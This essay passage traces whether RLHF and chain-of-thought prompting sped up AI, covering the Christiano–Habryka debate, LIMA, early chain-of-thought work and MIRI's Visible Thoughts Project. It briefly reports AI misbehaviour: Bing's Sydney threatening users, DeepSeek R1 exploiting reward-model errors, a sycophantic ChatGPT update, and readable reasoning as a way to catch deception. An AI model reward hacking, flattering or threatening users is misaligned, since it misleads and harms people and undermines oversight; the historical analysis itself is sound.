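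GPT-4 finished training that August, and people at OpenAI "forgot about chat for a little while". The first versions of GPT-4 trained to follow instructions were sometimes amazing, but they also made a lot up and occasionally produced "pretty unhinged outputs". Schulman's team kept working on chat and eventually combined its data with InstructGPT's. He thinks conversation made the task clearer for contractors, who found it hard to say what a helpful completion of a text would be but had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk.

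According to its launch post, OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. Contractors wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked the model's replies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free preview. An account on techyes (2024) describes the launch as a risky bet. The team thought people saw chatbots as unremarkable and stagnant, and Facebook had just withdrawn its Galactica model after it generated false research. Some of the team wanted to wait and launch with GPT-4.

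### Christiano and Habryka

Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He said that imitation worked nearly as well and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but also thought it increasingly certain that somebody would have done it anyway. He expected safety research in general to contribute only a small part of total progress in capabilities, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed up capabilities.

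Habryka replied in the comments that he was very confused to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF. He also doubted that others would have done the same work. He said that in the 1.5 years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

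Some of this was wrong. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so the gap was nearly two and a half years, which if anything helps Habryka. ChatGPT was also built on GPT-3.5, which was significantly more capable than GPT-3, so RLHF was not the only difference. And DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF by September 2022. But Habryka had asked for examples that did not trace back to Christiano's circle, and Sparrow does, because Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI, co-wrote the Sparrow paper.

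Christiano answered that three other differences mattered much more than RLHF:

- OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, whereas earlier models were for developers.
- Far more people could easily try it.
- People had not appreciated how good GPT-3 was, or how much progress had followed, and found out all at once.

He thought a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also thought people would have noticed what language models could do sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. He said it was reasonable to see the release as "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but not to assume that it brought in $10 billion that nobody would otherwise have invested. Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the excitement was mainly about a free, convenient chat interface.

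Habryka thought their main disagreement was about imitation. He argued that RLHF can train a model towards many more kinds of goal than imitation can, and that good examples to imitate would have been painful to produce. He also argued that imitation would have made it harder to stop the model from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem was that those chatbots ran on much weaker models.

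They also disagreed about Schulman. Christiano thought that Schulman's team would have built ChatGPT or something equally good without the earlier RLHF work, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models when GPT-3 succeeded. Habryka said that Schulman cared about safety and would probably have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

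### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano then asked how much money went into AI in total. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total varied by about 50% depending on the year, and that about half of that variation depended on which products succeeded. By that estimate, product success accounts for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is between 8% and 20% of that. He found this share believable for the most successful AI product so far.

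Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. An extra $10 billion is 5% of $200 billion and 2% of $500 billion, and he was "probably happy to agree" to an increase of that size. The argument then turned to how much sooner the money would bring artificial general intelligence. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and its comments contain these estimates:

| Who | What the estimate covers | Time saved |
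|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in total AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The same rise in a single year only | Under 1 week |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, all things considered | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

Christiano gave no formula for converting extra investment into time saved. If progress rose in proportion to investment, an extra 2% to 5% for one year would save 1.0 to 2.6 weeks. He put the effect of a single year at less than a week, so he was probably assuming that extra money buys less and less progress. He also guessed that his own work had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which matches his estimate of a "few days".

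Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT is higher mainly because of a multiplier. He thought that much of the $10 billion would go directly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and so would speed it up three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. Dividing his 8 to 16 weeks by four, the middle of that range, gives 2 to 4 weeks, which falls within Christiano's range. There is little evidence for the multiplier, which Habryka said came from an earlier random guess that a dollar spent on general AI research speeds up AGI ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and for new investment attracting more.

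A few days later, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, which would increase it from 8–16 weeks to 12–24 weeks.

Habryka and Christiano disagree more about RLHF itself, and the multiplier explains only part of that difference. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which on his original figures is a speedup of at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained by imitation would have had nearly the same impact, and that someone else would soon have developed RLHF. On his view, RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT's impact, and the people who developed it early contributed even less.

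Habryka also had worries that can't be measured in weeks. He thought ChatGPT would draw more companies into the race, and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AI labs and make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that large companies often favour regulation that they can afford and smaller competitors can't, and that a sudden wave of AI products might make the public more willing to support regulation.

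### Would imitation have worked as well?

In the InstructGPT experiments, contractors preferred the full model 73.4% of the time over a version trained only to imitate demonstrations, where 50% would mean no difference. This large gap counts against Christiano's "nearly as well". But imitation alone still beat GPT-3 with the best prompt Almeida could find, so RLHF added to a gain that imitation had already produced.

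The comparison also used a simple kind of imitation. Schulman told Patel that a single round of training on human-written replies would not have been enough for something like ChatGPT. Even excellent replies are hard for a model to copy if it would never have produced anything like them. A team that avoided reinforcement learning would have needed several rounds, with people editing the model's own replies each time. He thought this could have got "pretty close", but not easily. He also thought that a chat interface on an earlier OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning would have come fairly close to ChatGPT. This supports Christiano's point about the interface but doesn't show how well a model would have done without RLHF. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT was "fundamentally the same technology" as the models the company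 offered to developers, with RLHF as perhaps a small difference.

OpenAI argued that training a model to imitate human answers can cause trouble, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but a human demonstrator writes what the human knows. Suppose a contractor looks up the date of an obscure battle and includes it in a reply. If the model has never learned the date, training on this reply teaches it to state dates confidently whether or not it knows them. In reinforcement learning, raters judge the model's own answers, and they can prefer an admission of ignorance to a wrong date. But they first have to notice that the date is wrong, and OpenAI acknowledged that its reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check against.

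The closest thing to a test in a real product is a comparison of two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that people rated best. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano thought the differences between them were real but modest. One commenter who used the models most days noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and a much less clear one after that. Another found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation, but on the day ChatGPT came out thought it was obviously better.

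These impressions don't isolate the effect of RLHF. The original GPT-3 had an older base model than the other two, so part of the big improvement came from better pre-training. OpenAI may also have used different data for text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-002 already relied on human ratings of its outputs, which some commenters considered a form of reinforcement learning. So the comparison can at best show how much the reward model and PPO added to a system that already learned from human ratings. Christiano's estimate depends more on whether OpenAI would have collected those ratings without its earlier work on RLHF.

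### Bing's Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its Bing search engine. Sydney soon became notorious for insulting and threatening users. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and trained the chatbot by imitation. Habryka concluded that, if Gwern was right, RLHF made the difference between an economically viable product and an unviable one. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

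Microsoft has since confirmed part of Gwern's guess. In March 2023 its head of consumer marketing, Yusuf Mehdi, announced in a blog post quoted by techyes that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, "customized for search". The evidence for the other part, that Microsoft had left out RLHF, is indirect. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on making the model behave responsibly, described fine-tuning it and automatically classifying thousands of simulated conversations, but did not mention RLHF. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that reducing bizarre answers would take more training. Gwern was probably right, but neither Bird nor Mehdi said so outright.

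Even if he was, Sydney is weak evidence about imitation done well. It often repeated itself, and one commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot did not, although neither used full RLHF. This suggests Microsoft's training was poor. Microsoft was also in a hurry, and Sydney could search the web, where it found articles about its own misbehaviour. Some of its personality was deliberate. According to Summify's summary of a 2026 interview, Mikhail Parakhin, who had worked on Bing, described putting significant effort into shaping it.

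Schulman's account gives another reason for caution. He says the first versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI put through its own instruction-following training, which by then included reinforcement learning, also produced unhinged outputs. GPT-4 was evidently hard to control even for the people with the most experience of RLHF. Microsoft also kept Bing's chatbot online, and one of its first remedies was to limit conversation length, which needs no new training.

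Sydney supports a narrower version of Habryka's argument. Another commenter suggested that models trained with RLHF and models trained by imitation differ only modestly in the quality of their good answers, but more in how often they give terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot to millions of people cares a great deal about terrible answers. Gwern made a similar point about text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, whose scores on ordinary tests might be poor predictors of how well each would hold up against people trying to abuse it.

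### LIMA

Six months after ChatGPT came out, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) published *LIMA*, which tested how far careful imitation could go. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. People judged the resulting model's answers to be as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time, and GPT-4's 43% of the time.

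This is the best evidence for Christiano's side. It also addresses the weakness that Stiennon and colleagues noted in their own comparison, because the examples to imitate were much better. But the base model was also different, so the result does not show that imitation beats RLHF on the same model. Zhou and colleagues also say that their model was less robust than commercial ones, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer, as Habryka would expect. Zhou and colleagues also had the advantage of working after ChatGPT, when people already knew what a good chatbot's answers looked like.

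### Would somebody else have done it?

Other groups were already training language models to follow instructions. In 2021 Google researchers published FLAN, and a large academic collaboration published T0. Both used imitation on collections of standard language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on each collection, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this more to the tasks than to the training method. The collections were full of questions whose answers a program could easily score, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming. A company with customers could have discovered this mismatch without any research on RLHF.

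Schulman's history supports Christiano on one point and Habryka on another. He gave Patel practical reasons for building a chatbot, and he had worked on reinforcement learning since graduate school, so he would very likely have tried it on language models. But his team used InstructGPT's methods and data, and would have started further back without them. Schulman later left OpenAI for Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, so Habryka may have been right that he cared about safety. That doesn't show he would have given up RLHF if asked.

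ChatGPT's effect was also limited because GPT-4 followed so soon. GPT-4 had finished training three months before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have attracted the public's attention anyway, ChatGPT attracted it about 15 weeks sooner. Progress towards powerful AI would have sped up by less than that, because the labs were already working on it before the public noticed. Without RLHF itself, OpenAI would have had to make GPT-4 fit for release by some other method, which might have taken months longer.

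On this evidence, Habryka seems to credit RLHF with too much of ChatGPT's impact when he says at least half, and Christiano's claim that imitation would have done nearly as well seems somewhat too strong for late 2022. If RLHF was responsible for a quarter of the impact, Christiano's range for ChatGPT implies a speedup of about two to seven days, and Habryka's original range implies two to four weeks. The remaining gap comes mostly from Habryka's multiplier, and the experiments provide no evidence about that.

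In the same discussion, Christiano said that people motivated by safety may have done more harm by helping to train large language models in the first place than by developing RLHF.

### RLHF alongside reasoning models

RLHF is a smaller part of training now than it was in 2022, when it was the main use of reinforcement learning on commercial language models. Developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which doesn't require a reward model that predicts human judgments. Lambert's textbook describes preference tuning as one of three main parts of post-training, along with imitation and reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

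The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of how it trained R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Most of R1's reinforcement learning relied on checkable answers. DeepSeek also used a reward model trained on preferences to improve general helpfulness and safety, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. It found that using the reward model for longer could lead R1 to exploit the reward model's mistakes, much as Christiano's Pong agent had in 2017.

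People's preferences still strongly influence how chatbots behave, and programs still cannot check most of what people ask chatbots for. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much. OpenAI leaders Nick Turley and Mark Chen discussed the incident and RLHF in the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI*.

RLHF may also have sped up AI by giving OpenAI a head start on reasoning models, an effect that neither Christiano nor Habryka included in their figures. Training language models on checkable answers uses algorithms similar to those in RLHF and much of the same software, and OpenAI's safety researchers had been building such software since 2018. The head start was probably short, since DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, although by then DeepSeek already knew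 that the approach worked.

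## Who discovered chain-of-thought prompting?

In July 2020, people playing a text adventure game found that they could get GPT-3 to write out a chain of thought just by setting the scene. Eighteen months later, Google researchers measured the effect and named it. Other researchers had been training smaller models to write out their steps since at least 2017. Very little of this was safety research, so the history looks quite different from that of RLHF.

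### Training models to show their work

In May 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues, at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, published *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, a method for solving algebra word problems. They collected 100,000 questions, each with an answer and a rationale (a written explanation of how to reach the answer), and trained a neural network to write the rationale before the answer. A network trained only on questions and answers has to learn the whole series of calculations without guidance, while a rationale provides some of the intermediate steps. They trained the network from scratch, using only problems of this kind.

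Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues, by contrast, wanted models to explain their answers mainly so that people could see why a model had given an answer, a goal researchers call interpretability. *e-SNLI* (2018) used a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first sentence describes a man playing a guitar on stage and the second describes him sleeping, the answer is a contradiction, and the explanation is that people don't play the guitar while asleep. Camburu's team collected explanations like this from people and trained models to write their own. One model wrote the explanation first and then chose its answer from the explanation alone.

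Both teams had models write out their reasoning before answering, which is the core of chain-of-thought prompting. But both needed a large set of explanations written by people, and a new round of training for each task.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a game in which the player types what a character says or does, and a language model writes what happens next. From July 2020, subscribers could play a version that ran on GPT-3. OpenAI then gave direct access to GPT-3 only to people it invited, so the game was an easy way to try the most powerful language model of the time for about $5 a month.

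GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic. In *NN Inner Monologue*, his page on the technique, Gwern recounts that players and early users of OpenAI's own service got better results by setting up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step. GPT-3 could often do a multiplication this way that it usually got wrong when simply asked for the answer.

The fiction helped because GPT-3 was a base model and did not reliably follow requests. Gwern points out that people rarely show their work in ordinary writing, so a model trained to imitate that writing tends to give the answer immediately. In a scene where one character explains a sum to another, the most natural continuation is the working.

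Some of these players were on 4chan, an anonymous and notoriously crude online forum. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of a magazine article about them, reports that they asked a character to solve a maths problem and explain it step by step. One player thought it made sense that a model based on human language had to be spoken to like a person. There is no sign that anybody counted how often the trick worked.

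That summer Zach Robertson, now a PhD student at Stanford, wrote up a more deliberate attempt on LessWrong. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, he used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He first asked GPT-3 how it would do this, and after some confused replies they settled on taking one number off the list at a time. He then had one copy of the model remove the first number from the list and another copy add it to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the second copy wrote totals of 9, 12, 16 and finally 21, the correct answer. Robertson carried the results from one copy to the other, and twice asked for a new reply when the model failed to give an answer.

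GPT-3 had trouble with larger numbers. For 455 plus 38, it gave 483 instead of 493, along with a statement that it had remembered to carry. After some coaching it got several sums right, but then gave 1,241 for 115 plus 23. Robertson wrote that finding the right prompts was not trivial and that he had almost given up several times. One commenter suspected that the person writing the prompts did much of the work in demonstrations like this, although only a little of it here. Another, who had a paid account, tried to reproduce the results and got increasingly confused replies.

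Robertson called the idea "un-original" but said his was the first implementation he knew of. His method differed slightly from modern chain-of-thought prompting, in which one model writes all the steps in a single reply. The 4chan players' version was closer to the modern method.

Gwern highlighted the step-by-step trick on his page about GPT-3 as a striking ability that GPT-2 had lacked, and he says GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely. In February 2021 Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which recommended prompts that lead a model to break a problem down before answering. By then the idea had reached the research literature, but as advice with a few examples and no large test.

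### Scratchpads and worked examples

Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, approached the problem through computer programming. In *Show Your Work*, published at the end of 2021, they had language models write intermediate results on what they called a scratchpad, to get them to carry out long calculations reliably. For example, to predict what a short Python program would output, the model wrote down the result of each line before moving to the next. The same approach let models add numbers of up to ten digits. Nye's team mainly trained models to use the scratchpad, but according to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey of the field, they also tried giving a model a few examples in the prompt without any training.

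*Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in January 2022 by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, applied the idea to problems in ordinary language. They started from few-shot prompting, a common way of using large models. The user puts several questions and answers in the prompt, followed by a new question, and the model continues the pattern. In one of their examples, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. The answer in the standard prompt is just 9, while the answer in the chain-of-thought prompt includes the steps, that two toys from each parent makes four more and that 5 plus 4 is 9.

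They wrote eight examples like this by hand and used the same eight on six collections of maths problems. The hardest was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that OpenAI had published a few months earlier. They tested five sizes of Google's LaMDA model. The largest, with 137 billion parameters, more than doubled its score on GSM8K when the examples included steps. It also got six times as many problems right on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems.

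Chain-of-thought prompting made smaller models perform worse. On GSM8K, the score of a LaMDA model with 8 billion parameters fell from 3.2% to 1.6%. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense. The benefits appeared only at around 100 billion parameters, which helps explain why nobody had come across the technique before GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

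The researchers also checked whether they had been lucky with their wording. Two other members of the team wrote their own versions of the steps, and a further test used solutions that crowd workers had written for GSM8K. All of these beat the standard prompt, but wording could still matter a good deal. In the last version of the paper, from January 2023, Wei and colleagues report that a model keeping track of whether a coin was heads up scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. When they tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two authors failed to write a prompt that worked, and a third wrote one that worked perfectly. The commenter who could not reproduce Robertson's results may have had the same problem.

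In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, showed that the examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. They then gave that reasoning back to the model with a phrase asking for the final answer, so that they could read off a number. They wanted to show that large models can reason without examples to copy. Their main tests used text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated outputs.

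The table gives the percentage of problems solved without and with written steps. The first three rows come from Wei and colleagues, and the last from Kojima's team.

| Model | How the prompt elicits steps | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | Eight worked examples | 6.3 → 14.8 | 7.6 → 45.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | Eight worked examples | 15.6 → 46.9 | 33.8 → 91.7 |
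| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | Eight worked examples | 17.9 → 56.9 | 42.2 → 94.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | One sentence | 10.4 → 40.7 | 17.7 → 78.7 |

The PaLM result on GSM8K was slightly better than the previous record of 55%, which OpenAI had set by training GPT-3 on the problems and using a second model to check its solutions. Google used only eight examples, without training the model on the problems, which is a large part of why the paper attracted so much attention.

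The two rows for text-davinci-002 have different starting points because Kojima's team gave the model no examples, even in the comparison without steps. One sentence still achieved most of what eight worked examples did. It was also closer to what the AI Dungeon players had done, since they asked for steps without first writing out several solved problems. By 2022 the request no longer needed a fictional character, because OpenAI had trained the model to follow instructions.

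The players of 2020 had found a real effect, but the model they used, the original GPT-3, benefited from it much less than text-davinci-002 did. In the first version of their paper, Wei and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 did about as well as LaMDA, which scored roughly 15% on GSM8K, while text-davinci-002 scored 46.9%. Part of the improvement may have come from training on human ratings. Training on code may also have helped, since Codex, OpenAI's programming model, reached 63.1% with the same prompt.

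### Why writing the steps helps

Gwern offers a simple piece of arithmetic. Suppose a problem takes n steps, an error in any step ruins the answer, and the model gets each step right with probability p. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance of getting the whole problem right is

P(correct) = pⁿ

With five steps and a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all five right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. If the chance for each step rises to 99%, the chance of getting all five right rises to about 95%. A modest improvement on each step therefore makes a big difference to the final answer, and more so for longer problems: with ten steps, the chance rises from about 35% to about 90%. Gwern thinks that raising the chance per step from 90% to 99% by building a bigger model might take more than ten times the scale.

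Writing the steps down makes each one easier. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, and the text it has written is the only notepad it can update as it goes. In the baker question earlier, a model that has written down the number of rolls baked only has to subtract. Gwern describes this as the model using its own output as working memory.

The same arithmetic may explain why small models gain nothing from chain-of-thought prompting. A model that gets each step right only 60% of the time will get five steps in a row right about 8% of the time, and it may do as well by guessing the answer.

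PaLM's results fit this account. On a set of single-step problems, it scored 94.1% with or without a chain of thought. On MultiArith, which has multi-step problems, a chain of thought raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Wei and colleagues tested three other explanations on LaMDA, using GSM8K:

- The steps might help only because they contain the right equation. When the examples gave just an equation before the answer, the model scored 5.7%, slightly below the 6.3% it got with standard examples.
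- The steps might help only by giving the model more time to compute. When it wrote a row of dots before its answer, it scored 6.0%. This is fairly good evidence that the content of the steps matters, although a model that has never learned to make use of dots may simply waste them.
- The steps might remind the model of relevant things it learned in training. In that case, it should also help to have explanations in the examples after the answer. With the explanations there, the model scored 5.9%.

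They also read 50 of the model's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. In 46% of them, the reasoning was right except for a small mistake, such as a miscalculation or one missing step. When a program redid the calculations in the model's equations, the score on GSM8K rose from 14.8% to 19.5%. This fits Gwern's view that one bad step is enough to spoil the answer.

Gwern's formula is still a simplification. It assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, but reasoning models often do. It also assumes the steps are already known, though finding them is much of the difficulty of a hard problem.

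### The argument over priority

In April 2026, Alex Reisner, a staff writer at The Atlantic, brought the question of who came first to a wider audience with an article about the 4chan players and Robertson. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists it under the title *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. According to Lara Translate's summary, Robertson presented his idea in a talk in September 2020, did not know that he had contributed to a celebrated breakthrough, and now remembers little about it.

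Other websites retold the story as a scandal. Virtual Uncle's blog post *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google's Research Team Did* accuses Google of ignoring the players, claiming to have been first, and then quietly softening that claim when people objected. The gap was 18 months, not two years. Readers can check the rest against the different versions of the paper.

In the first version, dated 28 January 2022, Wei and colleagues describe earlier methods that relied on training, then write that theirs is "the first to use a prompting-based approach" to show that ordinary large language models can reason. In the last version, they make the same comparison without the word "first". They also give more credit to earlier work. In 2022 they cited Ling's paper in passing, in a list of work on generating programs. By 2023 they were crediting Ling's team with pioneering the use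 of written rationales for maths problems, and had added Camburu's paper to a list of earlier work that trained models to produce intermediate steps.

The claim disappeared, but the two versions do not show why. The researchers had rewritten much of the paper by then, adding new models and a longer discussion of related work. They may have wanted to be more careful, or a reviewer may have asked them to be. If they had changed the wording because of complaints about AI Dungeon, they would have had an obvious reason to mention the game, but neither the last version nor the main text of the first mentions it, 4chan, Robertson or Gwern.

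The original claim was hard to defend even leaving the players aside. Nye's team had already tried scratchpads with a few examples and no training, and Maarten Bosma was an author of both that paper and Wei's. Wei and colleagues could reply, as their paper does, that Nye's work was about executing programs. It is harder to see how they could answer Reynolds and McDonell, who recommended prompting a model to break problems down. Both versions of Wei's paper cite Reynolds and McDonell, but only on how sensitive models are to the wording of a prompt.

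None of this shows that the Google researchers knew about the AI Dungeon players and hid it. They could easily have missed a discussion on 4chan, and researchers seldom search game forums for prior work. Gwern's page would have been easier to find, but there is no evidence on whether the Google researchers had read it.

Reisner's title also gives the players too much credit. Ling's team had a model writing out its reasoning three years before the players did, and Gwern credits other early users of GPT-3 alongside them. The players didn't invent today's reasoning models either, which also depend on reinforcement learning. They seem to have been the first to find that a large language model could already reason in steps without special training, if someone asked in the right way. This was an important discovery that nobody had predicted before GPT-3 came out.

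### Was any of it safety research?

Robertson's post is the best candidate. He wrote of "amplifying" GPT-3, titled one section "Amplification", and published the post on a forum where many readers knew Christiano's proposal for iterated amplification. Another heading, "Factoring", resembles "factored cognition", safety researchers' term for splitting a task into small parts and giving each to a separate worker. His method also resembled both ideas, since copies of one model each did a small part of a larger task.

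At least one commenter seems to have made the connection, asking whether GPT-3 could do "a sort of distillation step", in which the amplified system first works out an algorithm and the model then writes code for it. The training step in Christiano's proposal is usually called distillation.

But Robertson does not mention Christiano, alignment or safety in the post. He says that his example shows how to "amplify GPT3′s capabilities", and the extensions he suggests are also meant to get the model to do more. Christiano's amplification was a way to supervise AI, which Robertson's experiment did not involve. In *GPT3*, the slides for a talk on the model, Robertson listed "chaining", or breaking questions up, as one of several tricks for writing prompts, and again did not mention safety. He probably borrowed the vocabulary of safety research for a different purpose. Even if Christiano's idea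 inspired him, the players on 4chan had found much the same trick without it.

Wei and colleagues were more explicit about their goals. They list four attractions of a chain of thought, including that it suggests how a model may have reached its answer, so people can see where the reasoning went wrong. A safety researcher would consider this very important, but Wei and colleagues call interpretability "just a side effect" in both versions and say that their goal was to let models break problems into steps. In the last version, they also answer a conference checklist question about possible harms to society, saying that they expected none as a direct result of the work. People worried about speeding up dangerous AI would probably have said more.

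Camburu's team came closest to a safety motive, because they wanted models whose decisions people could understand. That goal is much older than the concern about catastrophic AI, and many researchers share it for ordinary reasons, such as finding bugs or deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. Safety researchers came to care a great deal about written reasoning, but their interest is separate from how people discovered the prompt.

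### Dividing the credit

Ling and colleagues have the best claim to the general idea that a model should write out its steps in words before it answers. Wei and colleagues came to agree with this attribution. The AI Dungeon players and other early users of GPT-3 deserve the credit for the more specific idea of getting the steps with a prompt alone, and Robertson's post is the clearest surviving record from the time.

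RLHF worked on small problems years before it worked on a large language model. Chain-of-thought prompting does not work on small models, so making it work at all and making it work on a large model were nearly the same event. Players got it to work in some impressive conversations with GPT-3. Nye's team showed that written steps reliably helped with programs and long sums. Wei and colleagues showed the same for a wide range of ordinary questions, with comparisons that ruled out several other explanations. A reader of Robertson's post could reasonably have doubted that there was any general effect, but this was much harder to doubt after the Google paper.

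The name also comes from them. Nearly everyone now says "chain of thought", though Gwern still prefers "inner monologue" and some technical writing uses "scratchpad". Kojima's team deserves some credit for spreading the technique, since anyone could remember their sentence and type it at the end of a question.

Within two years of GPT-3's release, hobbyists, independent writers and researchers at Google had all arrived at versions of chain-of-thought prompting. None of these groups was a safety team, and it would be hard to argue that any one of them was essential. The technique was very easy to try, and anyone who wanted better answers from a large model had a reason to do so.

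## What did safety researchers want from chain of thought?

Safety researchers mainly wanted to read a model's chain of thought, because people have a chance to catch a bad plan in time if the model writes it out before acting. Most of those who pursued this idea built on the work of others who were trying to get better answers from models, so the influence ran largely from capabilities research to safety research. The clearest exception is a project that began before Google's chain-of-thought paper came out.

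### The Visible Thoughts Project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked on the dangers of advanced AI longer than almost anyone. In November, two months before the Google paper, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered $1.2 million to people who could write stories annotated with the thinking behind them.

The stories followed the format of AI Dungeon, with a "dungeon master" responding to each of the player's actions. MIRI wanted writers to record the dungeon master's thoughts before each new piece of story. In MIRI's example, the player's character hears a shout at a magical academy and asks a friend, Lior, what it was. According to the dungeon master's notes, the shout came from Morven, an aggressive fire mage who has just met a zombie. Lior knows Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In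 the story text that follows, Lior says it sounded like Morven and hopes the academy isn't about to catch fire.

MIRI planned to train a large model such as GPT-3 on these stories. In one mode, the model would read the story so far and write the next thought. In the other, it would read the story and the thought, and write the next piece of text. Someone reading the thoughts should then be able to predict where the story was going. People could also edit a thought, for instance so that Lior knew about the zombie, and see whether the story changed to match.

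The editing test is the more important one. One commenter objected that a model could learn to predict thoughts and story text by unrelated means, so no one could learn anything from the thoughts about how it produced the story. If editing a thought changes the story in the expected way, the thought has at least some effect on it.

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI and wrote the announcement, explained that many plans for aligning AI assume that people will be able to follow an AI's thinking, for example to catch early signs of deception. He had little hope for these plans, but he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wanted evidence on whether modern AI could work through readable steps at all. They also thought that MIRI most lacked people who could run projects, and hoped the prizes would help find them.

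MIRI guessed that it needed about 100 stories, which would take a single author 20 years to write. Each would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words. A commenter from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, pointed out that language models of the time could take in only about 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, far less than a 600-page story. MIRI agreed to pay for shorter pieces too. The first one it accepted had 266 steps and earned $5,320. MIRI withdrew the large prizes in 2023 and shut the project down in May 2024.

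MIRI had expected to need about 30 million words of examples. Google's researchers soon got useful chains of thought from eight worked examples in a prompt, though for short maths problems rather than long stories. There is no sign that the Google team took anything from MIRI, whose announcement came too late to influence their paper much.

It is less clear how much MIRI knew about the prompting results. Soares mentioned that others were publishing related work and linked to an exploration co-written by the EleutherAI commenter. Gwern lists EleutherAI among the groups that rediscovered the step-by-step trick, so MIRI had probably seen something close to it. But Soares did not mention that AI Dungeon players had used the trick for arithmetic. Readers later posted links to Google's scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers under the announcement.

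### Did anyone have the idea earlier and keep quiet?

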